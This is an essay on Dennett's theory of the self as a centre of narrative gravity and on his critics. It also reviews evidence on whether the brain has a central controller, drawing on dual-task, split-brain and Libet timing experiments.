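Selves are much more complicated than centres of gravity, so Dennett also compared them with characters in novels. The obvious objection is that a novel needs an author. Herman Melville, a real person, invented Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*. If only a real self can invent a fictional one, selves can't all be fictions.

In 1992, Dennett replied by imagining a computer that writes novels. Its designers don't know what it will write. It prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by Gilbert's life story. Dennett stipulates that the computer isn't conscious and doesn't understand what it is doing. Readers can still get to know Gilbert, guess what he will do next and argue about his motives. Gilbert is distinct from the machine, as Ishmael is from Melville, but the machine that invented him has no self.

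Now suppose the computer has wheels and a camera, and Gilbert's adventures match its own. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes someone who looks like you hitting Gilbert with a bat. If somebody locks the robot in a closet, it calls for help, and after you let it out, you get a thank-you note from Gilbert. Dennett thought human beings are like this. A brain produces the words and movements that other people interpret as a character's, but the brain isn't that character and, like the computer, doesn't know what it is doing.

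Some questions about fictional characters have no answer, which Dennett illustrates with an example borrowed from the philosopher David Lewis. Sherlock Holmes doesn't have three nostrils, although Arthur Conan Doyle never says so, because readers can assume that his nose is normal. But nothing in the stories settles whether he has a mole on his left shoulder blade, so there is no fact about it. A real person such as Aristotle either had such a mole or didn't, even if nobody can ever find out.

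An author can later settle questions that a novel leaves open. When Dennett wrote, John Updike had published three novels about a former basketball star called Rabbit Angstrom. If readers asked for another about Rabbit's youth, Updike would be inventing facts, not revealing ones he had kept to himself, and Rabbit would become a more definite character. Dennett thought that people make themselves more definite in the same way whenever they explain or rethink their lives. The idea is closely related to his account of probes, in which a question helps produce the experience that the person reports.

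The comparison fits some questions about people better than others. A man who left his job may never have had one clear motive, and telling his friends that he did it out of ambition may affect how he lives afterwards. But the day he handed in his notice was settled at the time, and Dennett agreed that people can't undo the parts of their past that are already determinate. Whether the man had a headache that day also seems to have been settled at the time, unless one already accepts Dennett's view of experience.

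A character can also split in two. If Updike forgot his earlier books and put Rabbit in two places at once, readers might make sense of this by treating Rabbit as two characters. Dennett thought something similar happens in multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder. He suspected that therapists had helped create many of their patients' personalities by asking about them so eagerly, but thought some patients had a few before treatment began. Saying that such a patient has two selves means that her behaviour makes better sense as the behaviour of two characters, not that she has two souls.

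### Abstraction or illusion

If the self is a fiction, people may seem to be wrong to believe in it. In *Making sense of ourselves*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (2016) thought Dennett's theory was implausible, and that he hid this by using "us" sometimes for real human beings and sometimes for the characters in their stories. His 1992 essay provides some evidence for this. In it, he says that we are all "virtuoso novelists" and that the main character in each person's autobiography is her self. The novelists have to be human beings, because a character can't write the book she appears in. Yet when a woman talks about "me", she normally thinks that the storyteller and the story's subject are the same.

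Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, replied that Baker had missed the difference between an illusion and a theorist's fiction, such as the Equator. There is no line across the ocean, but ships do cross the Equator, and a captain who thinks it runs through Spain is wrong. Dennett also compared selves with dollars, poems and software, which aren't made of any material but depend on material things to carry them. A poem is lost only when every copy has been destroyed and everyone who knows it by heart has died.

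Dennett's theory is easy to misread partly because it includes both an abstraction and an illusion. The self is the abstraction. The illusion is the belief that the self is a part of the brain, a single inner source of everything a person means and does. A person can give up this belief and still believe in the self, just as someone who expects to see the Equator from a ship can give up that expectation and still believe in the Equator.

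This doesn't answer Baker's other point, that a person must already exist before there can be a story about her. Richard Menary (2008), in *Embodied Narratives*, illustrates the difficulty with a cricket ball that hit him on the forearm at 85 miles per hour. He thinks a living, embodied person felt the pain, and that it would be absurd to say a collection of stories did. Children are also embodied subjects before they can tell stories. Menary concludes that the self is the whole human being, including the stories she tells.

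Dennett can agree that a human being got hurt and later told the story, since his theory depends on human beings to tell the stories. But then the character in the story can't do everything we expect of a self. It may explain who someone takes herself to be and how others understand her, but it is the human being who feels the pain. If we use "self" for whatever feels and acts, Menary's definition is better than Dennett's.

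### Can a story make someone one person?

The philosopher Avram Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, grants for the sake of argument that human beings lack the unity selves are supposed to have, but he denies that a story could supply it. He imagines a novel that seems to follow a woman called Eve from a farm to the city and then abroad. In the second half, readers discover that "Eve" was the name of two women. Hiller infers that whether there is a single character depends on what the author or the readers have in mind, and that repeating a name isn't enough to make one.

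A longer version of the argument, *Identity Problems for Narrative Selves*, applies this to Gilbert. Dennett says that the computer doesn't know it is creating a character. If so, it is hard to see how the computer could intend every "Gilbert" in the story to refer to the same character.

The same robot on wheels gets hit, locked in and let out throughout the story, so the name "Gilbert" refers to one machine. A human body could tie a life story together in the same way, but this shows only that the story is about one human being. The woman in *The Three Faces of Eve*, a famous case history from 1957, had one body and seemed to have three personalities.

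Hiller also uses the example of Holmes's nose against Dennett. If readers can assume that Holmes has an ordinary nose, they can also assume that he has an ordinary mind, with the disunity that Dennett finds in real ones. The hero of a life story would then be no more unified than the person telling it. We could declare that the hero is unified, but then we might as well declare the same about ourselves, without the story.

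This should worry anyone who thinks that telling stories unifies a disunified creature. Dennett needs only the weaker claim that the character in a life story is a simplification, like a centre of gravity. The character just has to be simple enough to remember and accurate enough to help us predict what the person will do.

Jeff Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, doubts that Dennett's account of the self as a centre of narrative gravity is accurate enough. If Tim sincerely thinks of himself as a loving brother because he has forgotten all the times he was cruel, and he then punches his brother in the face, his view of himself as loving doesn't explain the punch. Centres of gravity don't have this problem, because they don't depend on what anyone believes. If you became convinced that your head weighed 100 pounds, your centre of gravity would stay where it was.

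Sebo thinks Dennett combined two characters. One is the hostile character we would have to attribute to Tim to make sense of what he does, and the other is the loving hero of Tim's own account.

Sebo proposes that the self is a centre of *psychological* gravity, a simple, stable set of attitudes and habits that is the average of the person's changing ones. Suppose a woman thinks it 60 per cent likely that God exists when she is with religious friends, and 40 per cent likely when she is with atheists. If she spends half her time with each group, her centre is at 50 per cent, even if she never holds exactly that view. Similarly, if someone cares more about work when at the office and more about family when at home, the two may have equal weight at their centre. People aim to describe this centre when they talk about themselves, but they can get it wrong.

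Physicists can calculate a chair's centre of gravity because every part of the chair has a weight and a position. Attitudes and habits have no such common scale, apart from special cases such as probabilities. An average can also hide what we most want to know. Sebo gives the example of someone who keeps promises to people who keep theirs and breaks promises to people who don't. Sebo's average makes this person "somewhat trustworthy", but a friend who knew the pattern could predict the person's behaviour much better. Sebo accepts some loss of accuracy for simplicity. His criticism of Dennett doesn't depend on the average being the right replacement.

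Sebo also noticed that a false story can have real effects. A man who wrongly thinks he is a great artist may practise for years and eventually become one. His belief caused the practice, because the great artist didn't exist yet and so couldn't have caused it.

### Acting to keep the story true

J. David Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, builds a theory of action on effects like this. In a chapter first published in 2005, he argues that Dennett overlooked something about his own robot. A robot clever enough to thank you for letting it out of the closet would also be clever enough to warn you before it went in: "I'm going into the closet. Don't lock the door." Having said this, it had better go into the closet, or you might look for it in the wrong place. So it can keep its story true either by changing the story to fit what it has done or by doing what the story says.

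People also influence their own behaviour by saying what they will do. At the end of the day, you potter around the office and finally say "I'm going home". You weren't already leaving, but saying so gets you to leave. If your hand is hovering over a dish of sweets, saying "No, I won't" may stop you from taking one.

Velleman describes how this could work in the robot. Suppose it needs new batteries from the supply closet, but someone has also asked it to fetch a library book. One program pushes it towards the closet and another towards the library. The part of the robot that composes its story could say "I'm heading for the closet" or "I'm heading for the library", and the robot's tendency to keep its story true would then lead it to go there. Because either sentence would come true if the robot said it, Velleman thinks the storytelling part literally decides where the robot goes.

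It chooses the sentence that best continues the story so far. If the robot is stuck in the closet and has just said that it is frightened, "I'm breaking down the door" makes sense as the next line, and "I think I'll back up my hard disk" doesn't. In Velleman's view, acting for a reason means acting in a way that makes sense in this way, given one's circumstances and motives.

This may sound too literary, since most people go home because they are tired, not because it makes a good story. Velleman can reply that tiredness makes going home the sensible next step and still provides most of the motivation. He also accepts that the story has limited power. If you badly want to stay, saying "I'm leaving" won't make you go, and he counts this as weakness of will.

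Velleman supports his theory with psychological experiments, but they are old and not very strong. In a 1987 study, people were more likely to vote if researchers had asked them whether they expected to. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich found no such effect in a larger experiment in 2003. In a 1981 study, shy people acted less shyly when researchers led them to believe that something other than shyness was causing their anxiety. Promises are better evidence, since we already know that saying "I'll be there at six" often changes where a person is at six.

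Velleman also uses multiple personality disorder as evidence. Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey had explained a change of personality by supposing that a different subsystem takes over the brain's language. But patients also change their posture, walk and handwriting. Velleman asks why one personality doesn't tell its story while another does the walking, and answers that the patient acts out whatever story she is telling. Another possible answer is that the subsystem that takes over her speech also takes over her walk. Anger similarly changes both how people talk and how they move, even if they don't first describe themselves as angry.

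Velleman concludes that Dennett's theory, properly worked out, brings back the central controller. The robot has a part that decides what to do for reasons, so its story about a unified agent is true. Velleman thinks the same is true of people, writing that "we really are the characters whom we invent".

He is convincing about the influence of stories, but less so about the controller. Deciding between two nearly equal wishes is much less than controlling the whole system, and he doesn't show that a single part of the human brain does the storytelling. Many skilled actions also seem to need no story. Menary points out that an experienced driver changes gear without telling herself to, and that such instructions help learners but soon get in the way.

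### The termites and the ship

Dennett and Humphrey used termites to explain how a brain could manage without a central supervisor. Each termite does its own work, influenced by other termites and not by any plan for the whole colony. Yet the colony builds elaborate mounds, gets to know its territory and sends raiding parties against other colonies, as if someone were in charge. Dennett and Humphrey thought that a brain's subsystems could likewise produce purposeful behaviour by each doing its own job.

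Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, agrees that a lot of behaviour works like this and that there is no little self in the brain. But she thinks Dennett went too far, because she reads him as treating a person's running story about herself as a by-product that has no influence on behaviour. As an alternative, she describes a ship that steers by a map, an example Dennett had used himself.

1. The crew take sightings and read the instruments.
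2. They turn the readings into a position, and a computer marks the ship on a map of the surrounding waters.
3. An officer or the computer compares this position with the destination, works out possible routes and chooses a course.
4. The crew carry out the orders and the ship moves.
5. The crew take new readings, and the cycle starts again.

The crew could be automatons that obey orders without understanding them or knowing where the ship is. The computer could do the officer's job, and then nobody would have to look at the map. Ismael says that the screen in the main cabin only makes the process easy for us to see from outside. So the ship has a place that brings its information together and issues its orders, but no inner observer.

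Ismael thinks people steer by a map too, though a much richer one. It includes their surroundings, their thoughts and feelings, and their personal past. A ship can do without a record of its past once its position is on the map, but a person who remembers her past can keep a promise or carry on with a project that takes years.

She distinguishes three kinds of system.

| System | What happens to information from the senses | What guides movement |
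|---|---|---|
| Self-organising, like the termite colony | Separate streams feed directly into separate motor systems | The combined effect of parts that each do their own job |
| Navigating, like the ship | The system plots it on one map, with itself marked on it | Deliberation that uses the map |
| Dennett's model, as Ismael reads him | The system plots it on one map and deliberates | Subsystems that bypass the deliberation |

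Unlike a simple self-organising system, a navigating system can respond to things its instruments aren't currently detecting. If the ship's map shows a reef beyond the horizon, the ship can change course even though its instrument readings haven't changed. More generally, a map lets a system decide what to do now using everything it has stored, including things it learned at different times and places.

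In Ismael's account, the map also explains how a collection of brain processes, such as Block's federation, can have one point of view. She compares the mind with the US Supreme Court. The justices may disagree, but the court has a procedure for turning their views into a ruling. That ruling belongs to the court, not to any justice or to the spokesperson who reads it out. The court's "we" does not refer to an extra judge on the bench. Ismael thinks that "I" works the same way, and that looking for its owner in the brain is the same mistake as looking for that extra judge.

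The third system in the table is odd because it deliberates fully but never uses the result. Ismael objects that such machinery takes a lot of resources, and that machinery this demanding seldom evolves if it does nothing. Her objection isn't decisive, because a story that never guided its teller could still be useful if it persuaded other people to trust or help the teller. But it would be strange for Dennett to hold that the story never guides its teller, and there is good evidence that he didn't.

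### Did Dennett think the story was idle?

Ismael's reading has some basis in what Dennett wrote. Dennett and Humphrey said that nothing in a person's head corresponds to the self in her story. Dennett also called the self a fiction so often that it is natural to conclude that the story does nothing.

Ismael's own notes contain some of the best evidence against this reading. She quotes a passage from *Consciousness Explained* in which Dennett says that representing things to ourselves lets us be "self-governors or executives" in a way that no other creature can match. He says people can work out policies in advance and strengthen their resolve for an unpleasant task by reminding themselves of its benefits. In another passage, which Velleman quotes, Dennett lists self-control among the purposes of telling stories about ourselves. His theory of the Joycean machine also depends on such effects,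 because the early human who answered her own question could not have discovered this trick if talking to herself had changed nothing.

So the third system isn't Dennett's considered view. Ismael recognises that he often gives the inner monologue an important role, and says she doesn't know how to reconcile this with his remarks about termites.

They are easier to reconcile if we separate the self from the story about it. The self, in Dennett's sense, is an abstraction and doesn't cause anything in the brain, but the story consists of words and brain events, which do. Similarly, a treasure map can lead a crew across an ocean even if the treasure never existed. When Dennett and Humphrey denied that anything in the head corresponds to the self in the story, they left open what effects the story has. Dennett was partly to blame for the confusion, because he didn't always keep the two apart.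 Velleman points to a passage in which Dennett begins by calling the self an abstraction and ends by describing it as an agent's model of itself.

Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity because a centre of gravity is a fiction with a respectable place in science, one that physicists still use. Ismael's later account of him in *The Place of Selves in the Natural Order* therefore also needs correcting, since she still presents him as the leading defender of the view that selves are prescientific fictions that science has discarded.

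The remaining disagreement is much smaller than Ismael's table suggests. Dennett treats talking to oneself as one influence among many, which sometimes wins. Ismael thinks that in deliberate action information comes together on a single map, which then guides the body. She agrees that most behaviour bypasses the map, and compares its role to that of a chief executive in a huge company that largely runs itself. When Dennett wrote in 1992 that we are "not the captains of our ships", he explained that no conscious self is "unproblematically in command". That leaves room for people to sometimes steer themselves, with difficulty, by what they tell themselves. How often they do, and whether they use one map or several, depends on how the brain is organised.

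## Whether the brain has a central controller

Suppose a woman is driving and chatting to a passenger when a ball rolls into the road. She stops mid-sentence and brakes. We would naturally say that some part of her took control, but this could mean three different things.

1. Her brain has a fixed commander, one place that gives all the orders, to her tongue as well as to her foot.
2. Her brain has a fixed stage, a step that every decision must pass before she can act on it, wherever in the brain it began.
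3. Control belongs to a temporary alliance of processes, which holds it for a while and then loses it to another.

Descartes believed in a fixed commander, at least for willed actions. A fixed stage is a weaker idea because a stage need not control what passes through it, just as a sorting office may handle all the letters posted in a town without writing any of them. Someone who believes in temporary alliances can also accept a fixed stage, since the alliances might have to take turns at it.

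### The executive as a coalition

In his 2001 paper on fame in the brain, Dennett accepted that people have an executive, but called it "not a place in the brain but a sort of political coalition". The coalition consists of contents that have won the competition for influence, and it is in control only while it lasts. It forms because each winning content changes the odds for those that come after it. Once the driver has seen the ball, thoughts about children and brakes are more likely to win, and the end of her anecdote is less likely to.

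Neuroscientists often describe such effects as "top-down". Dennett thought the term was harmless as long as nobody took it to mean that the brain has a central controller at the top. In his view, the effects come from many processes that help and hinder each other.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote in 1998 that if a community of computers lived in his head, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge". Dennett replied that a theory that includes such a person only postpones the explanation. This is the regress argument applied to deciding instead of seeing, and it has the same limit. A single region built entirely from simple parts could still make all the decisions, and only evidence about the brain can rule that out.

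Dennett's paper doesn't mention any finding that would refute the coalition account, but some are easy to imagine. If the same few regions joined every coalition and controlled the rest of the brain, those regions would be a central controller. Damage to one region that ended all deliberate action but left people able to see, remember and move would also count against Dennett.

### Doing two things at once

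The best evidence for a fixed stage is the psychological refractory period, the delay in responding to a stimulus that comes too soon after another. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* sets out the usual explanation, in which each task has three steps: perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and carrying it out. In this account, people can perceive one stimulus while responding to another, but they can choose only one response at a time.

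In an example with invented numbers, a person has to press a key when she hears a tone and name a letter when she sees one. Each task takes 500 milliseconds on its own, with 100 for perceiving, 300 for choosing and 100 for responding. The letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone.

1. She has perceived the tone by 100 milliseconds, chosen a key by 400 and pressed it by 500.
2. She has perceived the letter by 150 milliseconds, but she can't start choosing what to say until 400, so the letter waits for 250.
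3. She has chosen the word by 700 milliseconds and said it by 800, which is 750 after the letter appeared.

For gaps of up to 300 milliseconds, the model gives

*time to name the letter = 500 + (300 − gap between tone and letter)*

With longer gaps, the delay disappears.

The model also predicts that making the letter fainter won't always delay her response. If perceiving it takes an extra 100 milliseconds, she will have perceived it by 250 milliseconds instead of 150. But she can't use it until 400 anyway, so she names it no later than before. Without the tone, the fainter letter would delay her by the full 100 milliseconds. In 1989 Harold Pashler and James Johnston found that dimming the second stimulus did slow people down less when the two tasks overlapped closely. This is hard to explain if being busy simply makes people slower at everything.

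In experiments, the second response can be delayed by half a second or more. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* calculates that a half-second delay at 30 miles per hour would add about 7 metres to a driver's braking distance.

It is less certain that the stage is fixed. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* explains that some researchers think the bottleneck is built into the brain, while others think people adopt a strategy of doing one thing at a time. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and his colleagues found that after practice, some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay. The limit also affects more than responses. *Adjustments of balance control during cognitive dual tasking* describes evidence that storing something in short-term memory can delay choosing a response to something else.

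A bottleneck need not be a controller, even if nobody can avoid it. A single-lane bridge limits how many cars can cross at once, but doesn't determine where they are going. In the example, the experimenter's instructions determine which key goes with which tone, and the letter waits because it came second. Handling tasks in order of arrival requires no knowledge of their purpose. A controller would have to compare the tasks and favour one because it mattered more to the person, and a delay alone is not evidence that the bottleneck does this.

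If the bottleneck is instead a strategy, something must have adopted it. This raises the question of control again, but it gives no reason to think that a single place in the brain is in control.

### Regions that join in everything

The most plausible candidates for a fixed central controller are in the frontal lobes. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* links activity at the sides of the prefrontal cortex to dual-task delays, including some that don't involve choosing between responses. These areas are also active in many other demanding tasks. The neuroscientist John Duncan calls them, together with some parietal areas further back, the multiple-demand network.

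In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people doing easier and harder versions of seven tasks, such as mental arithmetic and remembering locations. Much the same frontal and parietal regions were more active during the harder versions, although the tasks had little else in common.

Scans can't show whether the network is in charge or merely helps, so researchers also study people with brain damage. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and their colleagues examined 80 patients. Those with more damage inside the network had lost more of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, relative to an estimate of their ability before the damage. The loss increased gradually with the amount of damage, rather than happening all at once when some crucial spot was destroyed.

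Frontal damage can also leave problem-solving intact. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR, who had lost much of the underside of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the operation to remove it. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt and could take hours to decide where to eat. Other patients can repeat an instruction correctly but fail to act on it, which Duncan calls goal neglect.

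A central controller would presumably solve problems, weigh priorities and put decisions into effect. EVR could solve problems but not manage his life, while patients with goal neglect know what they should do but fail to do it. Different injuries therefore disrupt different parts of the controller's job, which suggests that no single place in the brain does all of it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the network is large and spread over both sides of the brain, so an injury could hardly ever destroy all of it and spare the rest of the brain.

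The scans are a problem for Dennett too. The same regions join each coalition, so the coalitions are less temporary than his comparison with politics suggests. His best reply is that these regions change what they do from task to task. In 2001 David Freedman and his colleagues trained monkeys to sort computer-generated animals into cats and dogs, and neurons in the prefrontal cortex came to distinguish the two categories. When the researchers retrained one of the monkeys to sort the same pictures differently, its neurons followed the new categories. The task determines what the regions represent, so they look more like a shared resource than a central controller with its own plans.

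### Control in a divided brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If control came from one place, this surgery should leave one half in control and the other without control signals.

Whatever appears to the left of the point you are looking at goes first to the brain's right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives what appears on the right, controls the right hand and, in most people, controls speech. In the classic split-brain studies, experimenters flashed a picture on the left. The patients said they had seen nothing, yet they picked out the matching object with their left hands.

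De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers on both sides of the present dispute, describe a split-brain patient called Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he had no idea why. In another experiment, a number appeared on his left, and he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him, until he said the right number. This looks like a game between two agents in one body, but the reviewers point out that Joe may have known the number all along and had trouble saying it.

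Outside the laboratory, these patients behave much like anyone else, and they report feeling unchanged.

Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged the classic view in *Split brain* (2017). As earlier studies would predict, the two split-brain patients they tested could not compare pictures on the left with pictures on the right. But on either side, the patients could tell much better than chance whether something had appeared, where it was and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered in words, with the left hand or with the right, even when they were confident of their answers. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent.

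The review by de Haan and colleagues describes a patient who was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left and better at naming them when they appeared on the right. This was true whether he responded with his left hand, his right hand or speech. His performance depended on which hemisphere received the picture, not on which one would be expected to control the response.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) replied in *Unifying control over the body* that two separate systems could produce the same results by cooperating. One hemisphere might cue the other through a tiny movement of the eyes or face. Either hemisphere can direct simple pointing with either hand. The operation also spares deeper connections, which could carry rough information about location.

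A much earlier patient, L.B., shows how well cueing can work. He could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took steadily longer as the numbers got larger. He explained that he counted silently until one of them "stood out". Because such cueing takes time, Volz and colleagues wanted to see reaction times for the spoken answers, which Pinto's team had not reported. Volz and colleagues also said that when the answer had to come from the other hemisphere, the patient could report where things were but not what they were. But *Split brain* states in its summary that the patients could do both, so the two sides disagree about the results as well as how to explain them.

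Patients in a newer study fit the classic account better. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum and one, B.T., who still had about a centimetre of it. In one test, the experimenter touched one of the patient's fingers, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other.

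| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| T.J. | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| N.R. | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| L.J. | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| B.T. | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When T.J. held an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing there, although that hand had located every touch. She could not arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then quickly copied most of the patterns. Bekir and colleagues saw no sign of unified control in the three patients with complete cuts.

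Some of these results are weaker than they look because the researchers tested patients at the bedside, often with only a few trials. N.R. correctly named three of the five objects he held in his left hand. The researchers treated this as no better than chance because they assumed he had a one in five chance of guessing each object. Unless he knew which five objects to expect, his chance was much lower, so some information about the objects probably did reach his speech.

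The dispute continued at a symposium in March 2026. According to the abstracts in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reported that some of the new patients did a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and again showed no unified control. Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, defended the original findings but stated the conclusion more cautiously. The team wrote in 2017 that the operation "does not create" two conscious perceivers, whereas de Haan now said that it does not *necessarily* create two conscious agents.

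T.J.'s results are hard to reconcile with a fixed commander in one hemisphere, since each of her hands could do deliberate work that the other couldn't. She might have a commander in each hemisphere, or one deep in the brain below the cut, although a deep one would not by itself explain why her right hand could not copy the patterns. The coalition account explains her results more easily, because processes that can no longer reach each other should form separate coalitions. It can also explain why the patients seem so ordinary, since both coalitions share one body and much the same surroundings, and have had years to learn each other's cues.

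Surprisingly, the bottleneck remains after split-brain surgery. In 1994 Pashler and his colleagues gave each hemisphere of some split-brain patients its own task, and the second response still came late. So two hemispheres that can choose separately may still have to take turns. This is further evidence that a bottleneck is different from a controller.

### Banishing the homunculus

If no one region is in charge, we still need to explain how people do what they intend instead of what comes most easily. Psychologists admit they have often explained this by assuming an inner executive that knows what to do. In 2000 Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver called it the "control homunculus" and urged their colleagues to replace it with models in which simple mechanisms do its work.

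Many of the models simulate the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" in green ink and have to name the ink's colour. Reading is the stronger habit, so they tend to be slow and sometimes say "red". In 1990 Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland built a network with one pathway for words and another for colours. A unit representing the task "name the colour" adds activity to the colour pathway. Suppose, to simplify, that the word sends 3 units of activity to the response "red", and the ink sends 2 to "green". If the task unit adds 2 to the colour pathway, "green" wins by 4 to 3. The task unit only adds activity and does not need to recognise either colour.

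But something has to strengthen the task unit when the task is hard. Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues suggested in 2001 that the brain measures conflict between responses, for example by multiplying their activities. The product is 0.25 if two rival responses are both active at 0.5, but only 0.09 if one is at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. A high product strengthens the task unit on the next trial. The model therefore exerts more control after a difficult trial, as people often do, although no part of it notices the difficulty and decides to concentrate.

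In both models, the programmers decided what the task unit stood for, so they still did some of the homunculus's work. In 2007 Thomas Hazy, Michael Frank and Randall O'Reilly described a model that learns what to keep in memory. It receives digits and letters one at a time. If the last digit was 1, it has to respond when an X follows an A, and if the last digit was 2, when a Y follows a B. It must therefore remember the digit while the letters change.

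The model has a simulated prefrontal cortex that stores items, and gates based on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain. A new item can replace a stored one only when the gate is open. At first the gates open more or less at random. When the model does better than expected, a signal modelled on dopamine makes the gates more likely to repeat what they just did. After enough practice, the model stores each digit until the next one arrives and updates the letters in the meantime. No part of it represents the whole set of rules as a person would state them.

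This improves on positing an unexplained executive, but it covers only part of what people do. The model needs thousands of trials with feedback to learn the rule, whereas a person can follow it almost as soon as she hears it. Researchers still largely cannot explain how one sentence from an experimenter can reorganise a brain so quickly.

### Pooling information without a ruler

Models like these show how control could come from simple parts. Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, argues that it would be a mistake to conclude that such control is only apparent, as it is in a termite colony. Her example of self-organisation is the slime mould, which usually lives as separate cells. When food runs short, the cells release a chemical that makes their neighbours release more of it. The chemical spreads in a spiral pattern, and each cell moves towards where it is strongest.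 The cells gather at the centre and form a stalk and cap, although nothing in the mould has a plan for building them.

A self-governing system, such as the ship that steers by a map, also pools information and works out a plan for the whole system. In this version of the example, not even the captain has an overall plan.

In *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) adds a jury to her comparison of the mind with the Supreme Court. The jurors argue, take straw votes and change their minds in response to how others are leaning, so the verdict depends on more than their initial opinions.

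Ismael says the extra step makes a system more flexible and also lets other people make requests of it as a whole, which they can't do with an ant colony. If you want someone to pack a suitcase, for example, you only have to ask her, and she coordinates her own arms and legs.

Dennett wrote that there was "no theoretically motivated threshold" between systems that literally have beliefs and goals and those we only describe that way. Ismael thinks there is one. On her view, talk of goals and reasoning is literally true of a system if a process of deliberation inside it helps to produce its behaviour. Her distinction is useful, but it may not give her a sharp threshold, because she accepts that virtually every real self-governing system also relies on self-organisation, in varying proportions. Dennett could agree and say the difference is one of degree.

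The shared map or verdict is closer to a controller than the dual-task bottleneck is, because it reflects what the person as a whole knows and wants. But it needs no fixed location. Ismael says the map can be "virtual and distributed", and she makes no claim about how the brain's cells produce it. A coalition of the kind Dennett described could pool the information. If so, a person can have central control while she deliberates, even without a permanent centre. T.J.'s two hands suggest what happens when the pooling fails.

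The philosopher Robert Rupert is more doubtful that deliberation deserves a special place. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, he discusses a 2005 study in which Marco Perugini measured people's attitudes to snacks both by asking them and by timing how quickly they sorted pictures and words. People whose quick responses favoured sweet snacks were apparently more likely to choose one, even if they said they preferred healthy food. Rupert concludes that considered opinions work alongside quick associations, not above them, and that the self is the whole "loosely knit team". The snack study is evidence that considered judgements don't always determine what people do, but Ismael never said they did, and she points out that a country can have a government and still be badly governed.

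## Libet's experiments and the timing of decisions

A considered judgement can guide a hand movement only if it comes before the hand is committed to moving. In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet, who had already tried to measure when skin sensations become conscious, ran an experiment that seemed to show that people become aware of their decisions too late to have made them consciously.

### The spot on the clock

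In the 1960s the German researchers Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke recorded people's brain activity on tape while they moved at moments of their own choosing. They then played the tape backwards from each movement. On average, a slow negative change in voltage began a second or more before the movement. They called this change the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential.

Libet and his colleagues (1983) asked in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* whether people also become aware of the urge to move that early. Participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. They bent their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment, and then said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. They also used the clock to time a weak pulse to the skin, which they placed about 50 milliseconds too early, so Libet also calculated a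 corrected time for the urge.

| Event | Time before the muscles became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, if the person had planned roughly when to move | About 1,000 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, without planning | About 550 milliseconds |
| Reported urge | About 200 milliseconds |
| Reported urge, corrected | About 150 milliseconds |

Even in unplanned movements, the brain activity began 350 to 400 milliseconds before the urge to move. Libet concluded that the brain starts a spontaneous act unconsciously, but that the person can still stop it in the 150 milliseconds that remain. Jeay-Bizot, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the neural correlates of spontaneity*, note that many people have gone further and taken such results to mean that consciousness has no causal role in spontaneous actions. On this view, the conscious self learns of each decision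 after the brain has made it, and at most has a moment to cancel it.

### Where the intention meets the clock

Dennett and Kinsbourne thought that this view depended on the Cartesian theatre. Their diagnosis runs as follows.

1. A participant reports that she felt the urge when the spot was at a certain position.
2. If this is to tell us when she became conscious of the urge, the urge and the sight of the spot must have come together at one place in her brain, where she noticed that they coincided.
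3. If there is no such place, some parts of her brain register the urge and others register the spot, at different times.
4. Further processes then have to judge which position of the spot went with the urge, and this judgement is itself spread over time.
5. Her report therefore gives her brain's estimate of when the urge occurred, which need not be the moment when she became conscious of it.

A participant might consciously decide to move her hand 550 milliseconds before it moves, but take another 350 milliseconds to shift her attention from her hand to the clock. By then the spot has travelled about eight minute marks round the dial, so she sincerely reports the wrong position. Or she may have felt no distinct urge until she moved, and worked out afterwards when it must have come.

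People were wrong by only about 50 milliseconds when they timed the skin pulse, which supports Libet's method, but they may be less accurate with an urge because it may grow gradually instead of starting sharply. Evidence also suggests that people partly work out the time of an urge after the event. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham had people press a button and played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later, which made the press seem later. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press. The beep could not have changed when they decided, so it must have changed their estimate. In 2007 Hakwan Lau and his colleagues also shifted the reported time of the intention by applying a magnetic pulse to the brain after the movement.

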